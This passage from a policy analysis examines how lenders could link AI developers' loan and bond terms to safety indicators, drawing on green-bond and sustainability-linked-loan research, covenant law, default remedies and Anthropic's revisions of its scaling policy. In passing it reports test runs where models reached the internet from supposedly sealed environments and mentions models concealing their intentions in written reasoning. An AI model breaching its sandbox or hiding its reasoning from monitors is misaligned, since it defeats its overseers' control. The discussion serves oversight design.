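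Borrowers in the sustainability-linked market have used similar methods, or at least signed contracts that allow them. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 bonds sold by the end of 2021. On average, the target date fell 57% of the way through the bond's life when missing the target raised the interest rate, compared with 36% when meeting it lowered the rate. Companies with high emissions were more likely to choose late dates, and some bonds let the issuer avoid most of the penalty by repaying early, close to the target date. Some large linked bonds have capped penalties, according to BloombergNEF. Turner, in *Banks draw ire as sustainability-linked loan given with zero KPIs*, reports that banks provided a facility worth the equivalent of £1.1 billion with no indicators, expecting the borrower to add some within 12 months. Kim, Kumar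 and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Lending*, classify about 37% of linked loans from 2016 to 2021 as having no public, measurable indicator or no public explanation of how it affected the loan's terms. Those borrowers' environmental and social scores fell significantly afterwards. They were also less likely than similar companies to draw on their credit lines, so the linked rate hardly affected them. Even the good results may owe little to the contracts. Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, find that linked borrowers default less often mainly because banks chose safer companies.

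### Giving outsiders access

Lenders could send in their own evaluators instead of relying on the developer's account. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this is possible. OpenAI gave it the model's unedited written reasoning and information about internal incidents. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A Checker whose findings change the interest rate needs the right to publish them without the developer's consent, although the developer could reasonably ask it to remove technical secrets.

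Even with full access to the logs, a Checker would probably miss rare breaches if it read only a small random sample. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a breach. A Checker that read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and it would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance. The Checker therefore needs to search the complete logs for warning signs, such as unexpected internet traffic, as Anthropic did. It also needs to test whether the logs are complete.

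### Indicators of procedure

Compliance with procedures is far easier to measure statistically, because a developer carries them out thousands of times a year. The formula for rare disasters also applies here. If a Checker picks 300 test environments at random, tries to reach the internet from each and never succeeds, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the environments allow access. That might take a few weeks, whereas excluding an annual disaster rate above 1% would take 300 years without a disaster.

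The Checker has to test a company's safeguards itself rather than rely on a signed statement. Before July, Anthropic would presumably have signed a statement that its test environments had no internet access, since it had told its models so and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration. An auditor who relied on that statement would have recorded a procedure that nobody had carried out.

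METR's report suggests other practices worth checking. METR was reassured that OpenAI refrained from training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions, and that OpenAI monitored its internal use of models extensively. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time would have helped it find its problem sooner. A Checker could verify all of these practices from training records and logs. A developer could follow them all and still release a dangerous model, but they are probably worth having because the 2026 incidents happened partly for lack of them.

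### Rewards for disclosure

Lenders can also reduce the penalty for reporting incidents. A developer concerned only with interest would report an incident if the penalty for reporting it were smaller than the penalty for concealing it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose outsiders would discover 5% of concealed incidents, which seems plausible given how little the victims noticed in 2026. If the penalty for concealment is 25 basis points on a $1 billion loan, or $2.5 million a year, the expected penalty for hiding an incident is $125,000 a year. The penalty for reporting would have to be lower than that, so it might as well be zero.

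Even if a report doesn't raise a developer's interest rate, the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity may still discourage reporting. But a discount for each report would encourage developers to file trivial ones. It would be better to reward them for looking for problems, for example with a discount for reviewing at least 95% of the year's test runs within a month, whatever they find. The lenders should also publish the terms. Kim and colleagues found that borrowers with transparent linked loans maintained their scores, while those with less transparent ones did not. That may only be because better companies are more willing to publish, but publication costs lenders very little.

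### Which indicators survive

| Indicator | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| No release before the model passes the published tests | Keep | Public release dates are hard to hide, and the Checker can compare internal ones with computing logs |
| Documented need for access to unreleased models | Keep | The Checker can sample accounts |
| Test environments that are really sealed | Add | The Checker tries to get out of a random sample |
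| Share of test runs reviewed within a month | Add | Rewards looking, whatever the developer finds |
| Late incident reports | Keep, revised | Count late reports instead of a percentage, and include notice to the victims |
| Number of incidents | Drop | Penalizes candor and depends on luck, but the lenders should still see it |
| Safety benchmark scores | Drop for now | Easy to train for, and they may only reflect capability |
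| Absence of disasters | Drop | The bond matures long before the record means anything |

The remaining indicators all measure conduct, so with present methods lenders can base an interest rate on whether a developer keeps certain promises, but not on safety itself. This removes one of the main attractions of a linked rate, the developer's freedom to choose its own method. With these indicators the contract names the method, and a developer that discovered a better way to prevent accidents would get no discount for it.

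The interest rate would still apply to decisions an earmark can't cover, such as whether to hold back a model that has failed its tests. How useful this is depends on the tests, which the developer writes. The draft clause stops the developer from weakening them later, but a developer that started with easy tests would pass every year and pay the lowest rate. Lenders would therefore have to judge the tests before signing, and most banks would need to hire someone to do this.

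## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites the promise

Suppose a developer sells a $1 billion safety bond, spends $400 million of the money on chips for its next model, and discloses this in its annual report. If the bond had the terms of a typical green bond, the bondholders couldn't demand their money back.

### Green bonds rarely make a binding promise

Hunt (2026), in *Enforcing Green-Bond Commitments*, searched for the contracts for all 42 green bonds that US companies sold in the year to May 2024. He found 16 contract documents and 26 prospectuses, and none contained a binding promise to spend the money on green projects. Most prospectuses stated that spending it elsewhere would not be a default. Eight of the contracts relieved the trustee, usually a bank that acts for the bondholders, of responsibility for how the company used the money. Hunt doesn't treat the result as conclusive,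 because he couldn't find documents for every bond.

*Green Bonds; Empty Promises* (Curtis, Weidemaier and Gulati, 2023) found much the same in more than 1,000 bonds that companies, cities, governments and international bodies issued between 2012 and 2022. Over the decade, the promises grew weaker and the disclaimers more common. By 2022, only 28% of prospectuses held the issuer to any green promise and 61% denied any duty to spend the money on green projects, according to Axios' *The trillion-dollar greenwashing market* (2023). Hungary's 2021 bond carries a typical disclaimer, that the government intends to fund green spending but "is under no legal obligation to do so".

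Curtis and colleagues also interviewed more than fifty lawyers, bankers, investors and officials. Many opposed legal liability for broken green promises because they thought it would raise costs and destroy the market. Some were reassured that issuers usually carry out the projects. Hunt gives one exception, the shopping mall developer Destiny USA, which sold tax-exempt bonds similar to green bonds. It promised enough solar panels to cover six football fields, a record fuel cell installation and a generator running on biofuels. It built none of them and blamed the economy.

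Lawyers know how to make such a promise binding. Three of the bonds in Hunt's sample, all from the utility MidAmerican Energy, prohibit the company from using the money to fund business with targets of sanctions. A safety bond could similarly prohibit the developer from spending the proceeds on anything except eligible safety work.

### Whether existing law is enough

The business law researcher Sergio Gilotta (2023), in *Green Bonds: A Legal and Economic Analysis*, thinks the law already deals with most of this. Unless the contract says otherwise, he argues, a company that spends the money elsewhere has broken its contract. If it never intended to fund the project, it has also committed securities fraud. Investors who want more protection can negotiate detailed reports and high penalties, and a company can accept them to show that it is serious.

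The first argument has a large exception, because most of the recent documents that Curtis and colleagues and Hunt examined do provide otherwise. The fraud argument covers only some cases because, according to Hunt, a US fraud claim often requires a statement that was false when the company made it and some intent to deceive. A claim against a developer that sincerely planned to spend $1 billion on safety but changed its mind when a competitor pulled ahead would probably fail. If OpenAI's leaders meant their 20% pledge when they made it, fraud law would not have helped the researchers who never got the chips.

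Gilotta is right that investors can negotiate penalties. Buyers of the first safety bond could insist on them, since the developer's lawyers would have no standard contract to copy. But green bond buyers have been able to negotiate penalties for years and have rarely done so.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2631* (2023) sets conditions for any issuer that wants to call its bond a "European Green Bond". It has applied since 21 December 2024, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Green Bond Regulation published in Official Journal*. Issuers must publish a factsheet, a yearly allocation report and an impact report, and an outside reviewer must check the first two, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *European Green Bonds Regulation adopted*. National authorities supervise the issuers, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The European Securities and Markets Authority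 supervises the reviewers, and can fine them between €20,000 and €200,000 or remove them from its register.

The regulation requires an issuer that chooses the label to undergo several checks that are voluntary under ICMA's guidelines. But regulators hold the enforcement powers, so a bondholder who wanted repayment would still need a contract term that provides for it. Gilotta considers the regulation unnecessary but harmless, because the label is optional and gives the private standards some competition. A safety bond couldn't use an environmental label, but a government could create a similar one. The most useful feature to copy would probably be the register of reviewers, because few auditors can judge whether an experiment is safety research.

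### Missing a target on linked debt

If a developer misses the target in its performance-linked debt, the interest rate rises automatically, without a vote or a lawsuit. Hunt notes that lawyers can write this increase as a condition. The developer then promises only to pay more if it misses the target, not to meet it.

An interest-rate step-up gives bondholders a stronger legal position than an ordinary covenant does, because it turns a promise about safety into a promise about payment. Under standard US terms, one investor can't sue over a broken covenant unless holders of 25% of the bond have asked the trustee to act and the trustee has failed to. But any investor can sue alone over unpaid interest.

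A higher interest rate is usually the lenders' only remedy when a developer breaks its promise. On Anthropic's credit line, the usual increase of 25 basis points would cost at most $37.5 million a year, and the company would know that figure before deciding whether to release a model early.

Some loans also let the lenders remove the sustainability label, after which the borrower can't advertise the loan as sustainability-linked. That might embarrass a developer that had publicized its safety-linked loan. But if removing the label also ended the adjustments to the interest rate, a developer that kept missing its targets would save money by losing the label. The contract should keep the highest rate in force after the lenders remove the label.

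US law limits how much a small penalty can be increased. Courts won't enforce a contract penalty, and under New York law an agreed payment can't be "plainly or grossly disproportionate to the probable loss". Hunt concludes that a step-up probably can't have the main purpose of forcing the issuer to perform, and that calling the payment something else doesn't avoid the rule.

The limit could be a serious obstacle for AI safety, because most of the harm from a reckless release would fall on people who hadn't lent the developer anything. Lenders who wanted a step-up of 350 basis points, roughly what might offset a four-week delay at Anthropic, would have to tie it to their own probable losses. Sending the extra interest to a research fund, as the combined bond does, might be even harder to defend as compensation.

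### Waivers, amendments and early repayment

Lenders can also agree to weaken a promise, since those holding a majority of a bank loan can often waive a term. If the largest banks in Anthropic's $15 billion credit line each hold about $1.25 billion, seven of them make a majority. These banks also have other business with the company to protect.

Bondholders are much harder to assemble. Even for the ten green bonds with the most complete ownership records on Bloomberg, Hunt could identify the holders of only about half the debt on average. The trustee can't agree to substantive changes on their behalf.

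Scattered bondholders are also bad at enforcing covenants. The trustee has no duty to investigate and may rely on a yearly certificate from the company. In 1998, its fee for an unsecured bond was generally $5,000 to $10,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much review of computing logs. A small group of banks can monitor a borrower more closely, and Hunt cites this as the main reason loans have traditionally had stricter covenants.

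| | Typical green bond | Linked bond | Linked loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the borrower breaks the promise | Usually no contractual remedy | Coupon rises | Margin rises, and lenders may remove the label |
| Who must act | Nobody can | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to for the margin |
| Who can weaken the promise | The issuer alone, if it stated only an intention | Bondholders, who are hard to assemble | Often a majority of the banks |
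| Effect of early repayment | Ends the promise | Ends the promise | Ends the promise |

Borrowers can usually cancel a bank loan cheaply. Repaying a bond early can cost more, because many bonds have a "make-whole" clause that compensates investors for the interest they lose. If a developer repaid a $1 billion bond with a 5% coupon four years early, and the clause discounted the remaining payments at 4%, the extra cost would be about $36 million. A developer that had spent only $100 million of the earmarked money could pay this and escape the other $900 million of its safety commitment.

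Lenders can discourage early repayment by requiring a developer that repays early to pay the full step-ups for every remaining observation date. On the combined bond, a developer that repaid after the first year would owe $22.5 million for the three remaining dates. The spending promise needs stronger protection, such as a separate contract with a research charity, which could still enforce the promise after the bondholders had been repaid.

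### When the promise is the developer's own policy

A lender can't avoid negotiating indicators by tying the interest rate to whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, because the developer can rewrite the framework. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

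The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also introduces a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments".

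In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they doubt that the company would ever have paused. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest revision to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

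A lender could accept all of that and still have a worthless contract. If the interest rate depended on "compliance with our policy", Anthropic could have released a model in March 2026 without the safeguards the old text required and still paid the lower rate.

Smaller revisions would have had the same effect. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. In 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees who try to steal a model.

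Under Anthropic's old rules on automated research, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model hadn't reached that threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to make the case. A lender shouldn't have to guess whether Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid the work. The timing doesn't prove that it did, and Anthropic did publish a report on the new model's sabotage risks.

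### Fixing the text

The contract can instead refer to one version of the framework:

> "Safety Framework" means the version in Schedule 2, which the Borrower published before signing. A later version replaces it only if lenders holding two-thirds of the debt consent and the Checker publishes an opinion that the change does not increase risk. If a later version is stricter on any point, its text applies on that point. If the Checker cannot determine which text is stricter, Schedule 2 applies. The Checker decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The Borrower may rely on a competitor's conduct to relax a safeguard only if the Checker confirms the facts in a public report. A Borrower that withdraws its framework fails every Indicator.

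The table applies the clause to four of Anthropic's revisions, as if a lender had signed just before each one.

| Revision | Rate tied to the current policy | Rate tied to the fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval rises from three months to six (2024) | The longer interval applies | Three months still applies unless lenders agree |
| Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders (2025) | The narrower standard applies | The broader standard still applies |
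| Pause commitment dropped (2026) | No penalty for releasing without the old safeguards | Penalty applies unless the Checker confirms the competitor exception |
| New reports cover some internally deployed models (2026) | The new duty applies | The new duty applies because it is stricter |

The sentence about competitors matters because freezing a version of the policy also freezes its loopholes. A lender that attached the 2024 policy without that sentence would have kept the footnote along with the pause.

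Giving the Checker the decision on thresholds addresses another problem. Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. Williams and Freund report that the company cited this as one justification for the rewrite. A higher interest rate would give it even more reason not to declare a crossing.

A stricter rule isn't always safer. Anthropic explains that the three-day delay produced better tests, and that it chose a longer interval to avoid rushed ones. A lender might reasonably agree to such a change, so the clause allows changes with the lender's consent. Always applying the stricter text could also discourage a developer from trying an ambitious safeguard, because it might be unable to withdraw it later. To avoid this, the contract could let the developer label a new rule as a trial for up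 to a year.

A fixed text doesn't stop a developer from abandoning its policy. Anthropic could still have dropped the pause and paid the higher rate, and if it hadn't drawn on the loan, it would have paid almost nothing.

### Making a safety breach a default

A stronger contract would make a serious safety breach an event of default. Under standard US bond terms, the trustee or holders of 25% of the bond would first notify the developer, which would typically have 60 days to fix the problem. If it failed, the trustee or the same share of holders could demand repayment. Some breaches can't be fixed in that time, because although a developer could replace misspent money, it couldn't recall a model whose weights it had published.

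Whether bondholders would use this power depends largely on interest rates. Hunt gives the example of a five-year bond with a 5% coupon. After a year, market rates have fallen, so investors accept a 3.5% yield and the bond trades at $105.55 per $100 of principal. The issuer then breaks its green promise, investors demand another percentage point of yield, and the price falls to $101.81. The holders have lost $3.74, but they would lose another $1.81 if they were repaid at $100. The table extends the example to a $1 billion safety bond and adds a case where rates have risen.

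| Yield after the breach | Price per $100 | Holders' gain or loss from demanding repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $101.81 | Loss of $18 million |
| 5% | $100 | None |
| 7% | $93.13 | Gain of $69 million |

If market yields were 4.5%, purely financial investors might ignore a reckless release, but at 7% they would have a reason to demand repayment over a minor breach. The penalty would therefore depend more on the bond market than on what the developer had done.

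Investors who cared about safety might demand repayment even at a loss, but they would need enough votes. In Hunt's ten best-documented bonds, funds with names suggesting an environmental or social focus held an average of at least 3.7% of the debt, while other funds and insurers held at least 46%. Some of the unidentified holders may be green investors, but the 25% needed to demand repayment would still be hard to reach. Even if they reached it, a majority could usually waive the default.

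Developers would resist this clause because a default on one debt can trigger defaults on others. Hunt cites a study in which 95% of large bank loans to US public companies had clauses that let the lenders act if the borrower defaulted on another debt or another lender demanded early repayment. About half of corporate bonds have a similar clause that applies only after another lender demands early repayment.

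Demanding repayment after a developer breaks its promise can make another breach more likely. Suppose a smaller developer has $3 billion in cash, a $1 billion safety bond and $4 billion in bank loans. It releases a model too early, and the bondholders and then the banks demand repayment. It now owes $5 billion immediately. It would probably first cut work that brings in no revenue, including the safety research that the bond was paying for. It might also rush out its next model to raise money, or sell itself to a less careful competitor.

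A developer with Anthropic's cash could easily repay the same $5 billion. Default is therefore a greater threat to developers with little cash than to those with the most powerful models. But lenders to a struggling developer would usually prefer to waive the breach in return for a fee or a higher rate, since a bankrupt borrower might not repay them. A fee of 25 basis points would cost the developer about as much as a year of the usual step-up.

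### Remedies short of default

Hunt proposes giving each investor the right to sell the bond back to the issuer if the issuer misuses the money. Bonds commonly include such a right, called a put, for when a company changes owners. Investors can use it without a vote, and because the breach isn't a default, it shouldn't trigger cross-default clauses in the issuer's other debts. Hunt prefers to set the price at the bond's market value, so that only investors who object to the breach have a reason to sell. If holders of 3.7% of a $1 billion bond sold, the developer would pay back about $37 million. That wouldn't leave it short of cash, but it also wouldn't do much to deter a breach. Hunt would combine the put with an interest-rate step-up for investors who keep their bonds.

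An investor acting alone might struggle to enforce the put if the issuer refused to pay. In 1994, a federal court in New York held that holders of a different kind of put had to follow the collective procedure before suing. The contract should therefore expressly allow individual lawsuits.

With a revolving loan, banks can also stop lending more until the developer fixes the breach. Unlike a step-up, this can matter even if the developer hasn't drawn any money, because the credit line is there for emergencies. It also leaves the developer with the cash it already has. The banks could still lend for repairs, such as retesting a model or closing a security hole.
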